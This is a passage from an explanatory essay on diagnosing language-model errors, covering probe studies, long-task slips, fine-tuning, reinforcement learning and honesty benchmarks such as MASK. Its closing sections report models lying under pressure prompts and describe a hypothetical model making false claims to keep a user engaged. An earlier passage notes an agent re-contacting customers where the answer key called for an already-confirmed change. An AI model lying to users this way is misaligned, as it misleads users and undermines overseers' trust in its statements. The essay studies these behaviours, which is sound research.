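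Each model answered the question once with only the two names and once with both profiles. It also answered two yes-or-no probe questions in separate conversations, each about one scientist and the deciding fact. None of the models could search the web. The table gives percentages for six of the eight settings.

| Model | Wrong, names only | Both probes right | Wrong when both probes right | Share of errors with both probes right | Wrong, with profiles |
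|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9 | 76.3 | 19.0 | 60.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | 37.2 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 55.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 10.6 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 45.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8 | 85.5 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 78.1 | 0 |

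With low thinking, Claude answered both probes correctly on 2,233 questions but still chose the wrong scientist on 424 of them, which accounted for 61 per cent of its 699 errors. It made only five errors when it had the profiles, so it could compare two people and apply a condition. With more thinking, the number of errors it made despite knowing both facts fell from 424 to 66, which suggests that most of the 424 were slips. Gemini's low error rate is less informative, because Gemini helped write the questions.

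One of the probes' two weaknesses is that a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Claude got exactly one probe right on 667 questions. If in each case it knew one fact and guessed the other with even odds, it would have guessed correctly on about 667 further questions, which the study counts as known. If Claude chose the wrong scientist as often on those as on the first 667, about 40 per cent of the time, they would account for 266 of the 424 errors. Excluding them would leave 158 errors, lowering the figure from 61 per cent of all Claude's errors to 23 per cent.

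The other weakness is that the probes cover only the deciding fact. A model might doubt that the answer is Witten because it does not know that he gave the Gibbs Lecture, which no probe would detect. The profiles also supply that information, so success with them does not prove that the model already had everything it needed. A tighter control would supply only the two facts the probes test.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to familiar associations that override the condition in the question. Fame alone does not explain the errors, because Claude with low thinking was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and 34.2 per cent otherwise. The researchers suspect the associations are between a person and a particular prize, post or institution, but they could not examine the training data to check.

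Another test used 500 everyday questions in which the prompt contains the deciding information. Error rates on these questions ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek without thinking. A similar question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking suits the distance but leaves the car at home. Missing encyclopaedic facts cannot explain errors on such questions, but without a separate test of the operation each question requires, we cannot tell whether the errors are skill gaps or slips.

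### When combining the parts is the problem

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) designed probes that cover everything the right answer depends on. They studied agents, which are models that act step by step, and mostly tested fast models that choose an action from a list without writing any text.

The researchers generated 1,200 situations, set in a household or in customer service. Each included a numbered list of four rules and a record of events that established eight facts. The model had to apply the first rule whose condition was true, or take a default action if none was. Only four of the facts mattered, and the probes covered all four.

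One fast model, JEV, answered the probes almost perfectly and chose the right action every time when it received the facts without the record. With the record alone, it was right only 79.1 per cent of the time. Adding the four relevant facts to the record raised this to 97.4 per cent, while adding four irrelevant ones lowered it to 75.1 per cent. Adding JEV's own answers to the probes raised its score to 96.8 per cent, which shows that the model had been able to extract what it needed.

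By the three-part test, JEV misapplied skills it had. But its errors were systematic. In 125 of 251 cases, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition was also true, and in 103 it acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned. Gathering scattered facts while applying rules in order may be a skill in itself, which separate tests of the facts and the rules do not measure. JEV has this skill when it can write down the facts first, but not reliably when it must choose in one pass.

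GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering, did better, choosing correctly 92.8 per cent of the time from the record and every time from the facts alone. It answered all four probes correctly for only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors came from misreading the record.

Li and colleagues also tested 19,663 more realistic situations from simulated households, games, customer service and other settings. Among the five most accurate fast models, 73 to 81 per cent of wrong actions came with every probe right. These probes did not necessarily cover everything that mattered, however. The researchers give a condition for deciding when a set of probes could be enough. If *S* is a group of situations with the same correct probe answers, and *G*(*s*) is the set of right actions in situation *s*, then

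⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *s* in *S*

In other words, at least one action must be right in all of those situations. If two situations have the same probe answers but no right action in common, a model could answer every probe correctly and still lack the information needed to choose a right action.

In one household simulator, giving JEV the facts needed for planning raised its score by only 5.3 percentage points. Telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or heating it, added 16.3 points. JEV chose the right sub-goal only 66.8 per cent of the time when asked directly, so many of the errors that looked like misapplied skill probably came from weak planning.

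Some actions were also marked wrong despite being as good as those in the answer key. The researchers calculated the consequences of each action in three simulators and found that this was true of 34, 64 and 96 per cent of the actions marked wrong for GPT-6.1 after a correct reading. As models improve, flaws in the key account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Small error rates in long tasks

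A model can be very good at every step of a task and still fail most of the time if the task is long enough. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *p*ⁿ. Its chance of success falls to one half after

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. At 99 per cent accuracy per step this is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent about 693. Failing a 69-step task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks any of the skills involved.

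Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible. They then tested whether that accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model saw one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model did not have to recall any facts or make a plan.

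All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B without thinking, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

The researchers also tested the parts separately. Models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. As with JEV, the difficulty was in combining the tasks.

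The models' own mistakes further reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in a conversation with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The larger the share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models, with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after one with errors. This resembles Codex writing more bugs after buggy examples, and pretraining is the proposed cause of both.

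Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing older turns from the conversation also helped models without thinking. Neither remedy changes a model's weights, so at least some late errors in a long task are performance slips.

Thinking also allowed much longer calculations in a single reply. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words without thinking, while its thinking counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent and uncorrected, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step.

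### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) interpreted failures on long tasks differently in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed paper from Apple. They gave models puzzles whose size could be steadily increased. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

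Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to nearly zero once puzzles reached a certain size, even for reasoning models. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

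Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

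Apple's revised paper drops the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. The main result still holds. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen concedes that the failures began before the limit but suggests that models cut long answers short before reaching it. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

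The two sides tested different abilities. A model that writes a correct program knows the method, but the computer then carries it out. The models in Apple's study had to carry out the method themselves. They probably knew it already, so telling them again would not have helped much. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the failure was in execution, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before they went wrong.

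Calculating how errors accumulate over long tasks helps to distinguish the puzzles. The table shows the chance of completing each one without a mistake if accuracy per move were constant.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | At 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | 90% | 99% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 8% | 77% |
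| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Occasional slips could therefore produce much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, though probably not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time. If its chance of success there was 95 per cent, the same error rate per move would give it about a 66 per cent chance with eight disks. It did worse than that, so its accuracy per move probably fell as the puzzle grew.

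Random sampling was not the main cause of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling and did worse when it always chose the highest-scoring token. A model can still slip without random sampling, because the highest-scoring token may be wrong.

River Crossing is better evidence of a missing skill. Models mostly failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and Claude typically broke a rule after about four. Small error rates cannot explain these failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. Researchers could test the skill more directly by showing a model many positions from partway through the puzzle and asking only for a legal next move that leads towards the solution. If it usually succeeded, the length of the task would be the more likely problem.

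### Working out the best choice and making another

Some models calculate the right action and then take a different one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B press buttons that gave uncertain rewards. A player has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that may be better. The researchers asked the model to write out a standard method for doing this, calculate each button's value and press the button with the highest one. The method adds a bonus to each button's average reward, and the bonus is larger for buttons the model has tried less often.

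The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. Even then, it pressed the best button it had already tried more often (58 per cent) than the one its calculation favoured (21 per cent). The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64 per cent, but the pattern is the same.

The model had the method and could carry out the calculation, but it failed too often for this to be an occasional slip. The failure looks more like a tendency to stick with familiar options. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. Reinforcement learning also made models explore more, but Schmied and colleagues trained only the 2-billion- and 9-billion-weight versions, so their results do not directly show that training would fix the gap they measured in the 27-billion-weight model.

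Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a newer model and a simpler setting. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, they asked gpt-oss-20b to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately.

The researchers also measured the gap across 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's view of its situation from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then used those estimates to calculate how much value each action lost compared with the best one. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after thinking. Its position was harder to read from its internal activity after thinking, so the improvement did not come from a visibly clearer picture of where it was. But the estimated preferences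 predicted 29 per cent of its choices among four directions before thinking and only 45 per cent after, so some of the measured gap may come from poor estimates.

With GPT-6.1, the mismatch sometimes looked like caution. In the customer-service tests by Li and colleagues, the right action was often to make a change that the customer had just confirmed. When the answer key called for a change, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead 16.7 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 to 7.0 per cent for four of the fast models. In another 5.3 per cent of cases it looked up information again. Together these responses made up 80 per cent of its errors in such cases. They may reflect a trained habit of double-checking, and a company that worries about irreversible changes might not count them as errors.

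## What each kind of failure implies for training

According to Corder, a teacher who systematically studies a learner's errors can see how far the learner has progressed and what they still have to learn. He thought mistakes don't matter to learning. For example, a lesson on the past tense will not help a speaker who gets it wrong only because they are tired.

Training can make a language model's slips rarer because they come from the same weights as its right answers, so Corder's view of mistakes does not apply to models. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital nine times in ten, further training might raise that to 999 times in 1,000 without teaching it anything new about Australia. Corder's view of errors applies better, but what the model should be taught depends on whether it lacks a fact or a skill.

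### Facts the model never learned

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers that contain missing facts fills a knowledge gap slowly and can damage what the model already knows, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

Researchers first tested what PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples and recorded the model's top answer and 16 sampled answers each time, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

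| Category | Share | Right answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 24% | Top answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | 23% | Top answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | 17% | Top answer never right, sampled answers sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | 36% | None | Where is Benedict located? |

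The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of Unknown questions. It learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, it began to fail on facts it had known before. A simple equation fitted the results well:

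accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at its peak to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes.

The researchers also trained the model on one category at a time. The table shows its accuracy on the test questions, in per cent.

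| Training examples | All questions, at the peak | All questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The most useful training examples were MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalled only some of the time. Training on them gave 69.9 per cent accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts, compared with 60.1 per cent after training on HighlyKnown ones. The test facts were not in the training examples, so the model had become better at producing facts it already had. This is good evidence that training can reduce recall failures. Knowledge gaps are different, because learning where one village is does not reveal where another is. The model never answered more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions correctly, whichever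 examples it was trained on.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and suspected that examples with unfamiliar answers had taught it a general habit of answering without any basis. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same damage in three other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, but identifies a different main cause.

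Researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, and by no more than 4 when they were codes. A learned habit of baseless answering does not explain this difference, because it should have done similar harm in both cases. A simple shortage of storage does not explain it either, because the model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name.

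Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. They tested this further with partly realistic names. With 10,000 new facts, the damage rose steadily as the model's internal activity for the names became more similar to its activity for real cities, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for fully realistic names.

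Interference between similar names may not be the whole explanation. In the 2024 study, learning new facts also worsened answers to types of questions that were not in the training examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Whatever the full cause, a method called self-distillation prevents most of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and continued with new facts while penalising changes in the probabilities the model gave to its outputs:

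total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + penalty for departing from the saved copy

Accuracy on known facts outside the training set then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. At those rates, a model that knew 100,000 similar facts would lose about 2,000 of them. With the ordinary method, it would lose about 15,000 while learning only about 7,600 new facts, 94.6 per cent of the 8,000 in the experiment.

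Developers who only want to teach a model a style of answering can avoid teaching it new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training only the model's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different tokens. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones.

Another option is to train a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the questions were Unknown and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent. But it answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 43 to about 36 per cent. It evidently could have answered some of the questions it declined.

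### Finding and teaching a missing skill

A skill gap offers more scope for training, because practice on one problem can help with others. The difficulty is deciding what to practise. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, as a teacher for models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Their method, STAT, starts from a list of the skills that a set of mathematics problems requires and a record of which training problems use each skill. It then has three stages:

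1. The student model attempts 1,000 problems that are kept out of training. A separate scoring model rates each step, and a low rating marks the problem as difficult for that student.
2. The teacher reads the student's answers to the difficult problems and lists the skills that seem to be missing.
3. The researchers choose existing training problems that use those skills, in proportion to how often each was missing. In a second version, the teacher writes new problems modelled on the existing ones, and the researchers keep those to which it gives consistent answers.

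One problem asks for the value of *k* in the equation of an ellipse. The student handled the geometry correctly and reached √(*k* − 1)/√*k* = 1/√*k*, which gives *k* = 2, but concluded that any value would work. A method that looks for similar problems would give it more practice with ellipses, whereas STAT identified the missing skill as solving equations and wrote an equation to solve.

The table compares the methods by accuracy on MATH, the set of competition problems from which all the training material came. "Similar problems" means problems that resemble the ones that were difficult for the student. These sets contained the same number of examples as STAT's.

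| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Original training set | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Similar problems, chosen | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| Similar problems, newly written | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| STAT, chosen | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| STAT, newly written | 50.2% | 59.4% |

STAT also improved average results on other mathematics tests, but its lead on MATH narrowed after reinforcement learning. For Llama, training on STAT's chosen problems scored 5.5 points higher than training on problems chosen for similarity before reinforcement learning, and 1.8 points higher after it. For Qwen, the best STAT version finished only 1.2 points ahead of reinforcement learning alone.

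These results show that targeting the step that went wrong helps, but they don't show that the students lacked the skills on the teacher's list. The most common "missing" skills were basic, such as arithmetic and solving equations. A student that solves most equations and occasionally slips could receive the same label as one that cannot solve them. Extra practice may help both, so an improvement after training does not show which problem the student had. To find out, He and colleagues would have had to give the students each equation on its own several times.

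### How far to trust automatic labels

ErrorMap, in which an AI model labels the first major error in each wrong answer, could supply labels for this sort of training on a much larger scale. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also gave the labelling model a reference answer and correct answers from other models, when available.

Labelling errors by kind can correct a developer's assumptions about a test. On three demanding tests that are supposed to require reasoning, about 44 per cent of errors had little to do with reasoning. They included miscalculations, miscounts and answers with a required part missing. More practice in logical argument would probably do little to reduce these errors.

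The evidence that ErrorMap's individual labels are accurate is weaker than it looks. A second model preferred ErrorMap's label 92 per cent of the time, but only over another category picked at random. If ErrorMap wrongly labelled a miscalculation a "Logical Reasoning Error", the second model could still easily prefer that to "Inappropriate Refusal". On one test, ErrorMap also found a mix of errors similar to what human reviewers had reported for GPT-4o. That is encouraging, but two sets of labels can have similar totals and still disagree about many individual answers.

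An error correctly labeled "Factual Error" may come from either a knowledge gap or a recall failure. These call for different training, so developers still have to test the model to find the cause before they choose a remedy.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills

In mathematics and programming, developers often reward a model whenever an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new skills or only makes existing successes more frequent. Much of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then

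pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will usually fail on a single attempt, but has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training can therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
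| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts before training than after it. On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

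Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had not given the models new reasoning abilities. But a model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model did better than the original model, no matter how many attempts each was given. If they are right, reinforcement learning mainly reduces slips, while examples from a better model can also close skill gaps.

Lucky guesses could distort the comparison. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would have about a 23 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The programming results followed the same pattern,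 and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can be learning even when its pass@256 falls. During training, the model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so more training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256. But the extra training can make the model's answers less varied and stop it from solving other problems that it now solves only rarely.

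When researchers followed a model with 7 billion weights through training, it began to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number. It may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256.

Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They trained the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on two difficult tests. There were no right answers to reward, so the training worked by making the wrong attempts less likely. When ordinary training on all problems continued from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

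The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on how the model was trained beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a partly pretrained model, but only pass@1 when the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. However, Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in their mathematics experiments, and some of their losses appeared only after more than 32 attempts.

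Reinforcement learning seems to do more than make likely answers likelier. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, adjusted the original model's probabilities in that direction on 120 AIME problems and found no consistent benefit. They then let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the original's. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3 per cent. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent.

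The original model could evidently carry out most of the steps, but it needed help at a few points where the solution could go in different directions. Choosing well at those points may be a separate skill. The substitutions also affected much more than the 4 per cent of tokens they changed, because the model continued from the altered text each time, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

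Pass@*k* cannot settle whether an ability is new, because that depends on how rarely a model can succeed and still count as already having the ability. It is more useful for predicting what training will do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a model is most likely to lose the problems it solves only rarely. To prevent this, it proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems.

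### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a developer collects 100 wrong answers that a model gave to history questions, many of which asked how old someone was at a particular event. The developer repeats each question in fresh conversations, asks for the relevant facts separately, prompts the model with passages that lead up to those facts, and tests whether it can calculate ages from given dates. The numbers in this table are invented.

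| Wrong answers | Test results | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Right in about 70% of fresh attempts | Performance slip | Take the most common of several answers, or use reinforcement learning |
| 25 | Fact usually wrong when asked directly, but right in a passage | Recall failure | Allow thinking, or fine-tune on facts the model sometimes recalls |
| 20 | Fact wrong in every test | Knowledge gap | Supply a document, or fine-tune with self-distillation |
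| 15 | Dates right, but ages wrong even when the dates are given | Skill gap | Fine-tune on worked examples of the calculation |
| 10 | Right answer in the thinking, wrong one in the reply | Trained habit | Correct the answer key or the scoring |

If the developer mistakes the 15 skill gaps for slips and uses reinforcement learning, there will be few right answers to reward. With a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, eight attempts include a right answer only about 8 per cent of the time, so probably only one of the 15 questions would produce one. For the 30 slips, eight attempts would include both right and wrong answers about 94 per cent of the time, giving the training a clear contrast to learn from.

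Mistaking the 20 knowledge gaps for recall failures could make the model worse. If its guesses are right 3 per cent of the time, eight attempts at each question would produce a correct answer by luck for about four of them. Rewarding those answers might store the four facts in the model's weights, but it would also encourage guessing. Fine-tuning on all 20 facts without self-distillation could damage the model's existing knowledge of similar facts.

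Underestimating the model mostly wastes effort. The developer might write lessons for the 30 slips, although the most common of nine answers would already be right at least 90 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent. Treating the 25 recall failures as missing facts would mean collecting information the model already has. Training on those facts may still help if the model sometimes gives them as its top answer. If it almost never does, the results for WeaklyKnown facts suggest stopping training early.

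The ten trained habits need attention before any further reinforcement learning, because a faulty answer key would keep rewarding the wrong answers. Worked examples would not fix the problem for long if later training rewarded the model for ignoring them.

Afterwards, the developer should test the model on people who did not appear in the training examples. If it now calculates their ages correctly from their dates, it has learned the skill. If it improves only on the people it was trained on, it has probably memorised their ages.

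## How honesty evaluations can tell a lie from a wrong answer

Comparing a model's answers with the truth can help a developer improve its accuracy, but it is not enough to test honesty, because a model that says something false may be mistaken. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement "has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety". The user would read the same sentence whether the model had no good information about the supplement, had the negative evidence but had learned in training to agree with users, or was pursuing a goal that the false claim serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

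Honesty tests therefore compare what a model says with what it believes. Belief here means the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to answer differently. The table shows how a model's answer about the capital of Australia can be honest but wrong, or dishonest but right.

| The model's belief | What it says | Is the statement honest? | Is the belief accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
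| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |

A test that only checked statements against the truth would fail the model that honestly says "Sydney" and pass the model in the last row, which tried to mislead but told the truth by accident.

### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind, which Anthropic and xAI have both used on their models. The paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true. The test has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public.

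Each example contains a proposition with a gap, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was ___", the true value (here 11.4 per cent), and a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false. For this proposition, the prompt might ask for a speech by an official who claims to have almost ended poverty.

To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it the question three times in neutral terms. If the proposition can only be true or false, they also ask two indirect questions. A second model, the judge, extracts the value each reply commits to, and a program compares the values. A vague reply such as "some people say" does not count as a commitment.

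If the neutral answers disagree, or the model does not know, the example goes into a "no belief" category and cannot count as a lie. A model that lacks the knowledge and guesses 9 per cent once and 14 per cent the next time is therefore not counted as lying. A model that repeats the same wrong guess is treated as having a false belief, which is reasonable because it can still be honest or dishonest about that belief. In one group of examples, the prompt supplies the facts, so the researchers ask no neutral questions.

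Ren and colleagues report accuracy as the share of examples in which the model's belief is true. Their honesty score is 100 per cent minus the share of examples in which the model lies. The table gives results for five of the models, in per cent. The fourth column, calculated from the first two, leaves out evasive replies and examples without a belief.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of honest and lying replies | Accuracy |
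|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 36 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 67 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 82 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 56 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 49 | 23.0 |

The official MASK honesty score makes weak models look more honest than they are. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4, mainly because the small model seldom both held a belief and took a clear position on it. When it did, it lied about half the time, more often than Claude. A reader commenting on the researchers' forum post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, raised this objection and suggested a score that compares only honest and lying replies.

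The same problem affects the study's best-known result. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). Larger models have more beliefs, and so more opportunities to contradict them. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples where the model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. On a stricter measure, which counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten runs, the correlation disappeared. In their post, they say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but are not confident that it gets worse.

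In a check of 150 examples, the automated procedure's labels matched hand labels 86.4 per cent of the time. The roughly 20 disagreements could move a model's score by several points if most of them were in the same direction.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a follow-up question that removed the pressure to lie. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognise its false statements, but it does not show that the model made them on purpose, because a model that had made them through a slip would probably retract them too.

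### Scores in 2026

Newer models score much higher on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests, gives honesty scores of 89.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 95.4 for Mythos Preview. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often asserted things it knew to be false when asked to in the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the service.

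The Grok models show an even larger change. According to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set itself a limit of 50 per cent dishonesty in 2025 and then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. In 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reported 0.67 per cent, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reported 1.90 per cent.

These last two figures come from "MASK-Rectified", which does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, so some of the fall must come from the change in grading. Training probably contributed as well, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest made it lie less often. Nobody can say how much each contributed without scores for one model under both kinds of grading.

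### When a slip counts as a lie

MASK's main weakness is that it cannot tell a performance slip under the pressure prompt from a lie. Ren and colleagues do not check whether a model meant to mislead and instead rely on the prompts to create that intent.

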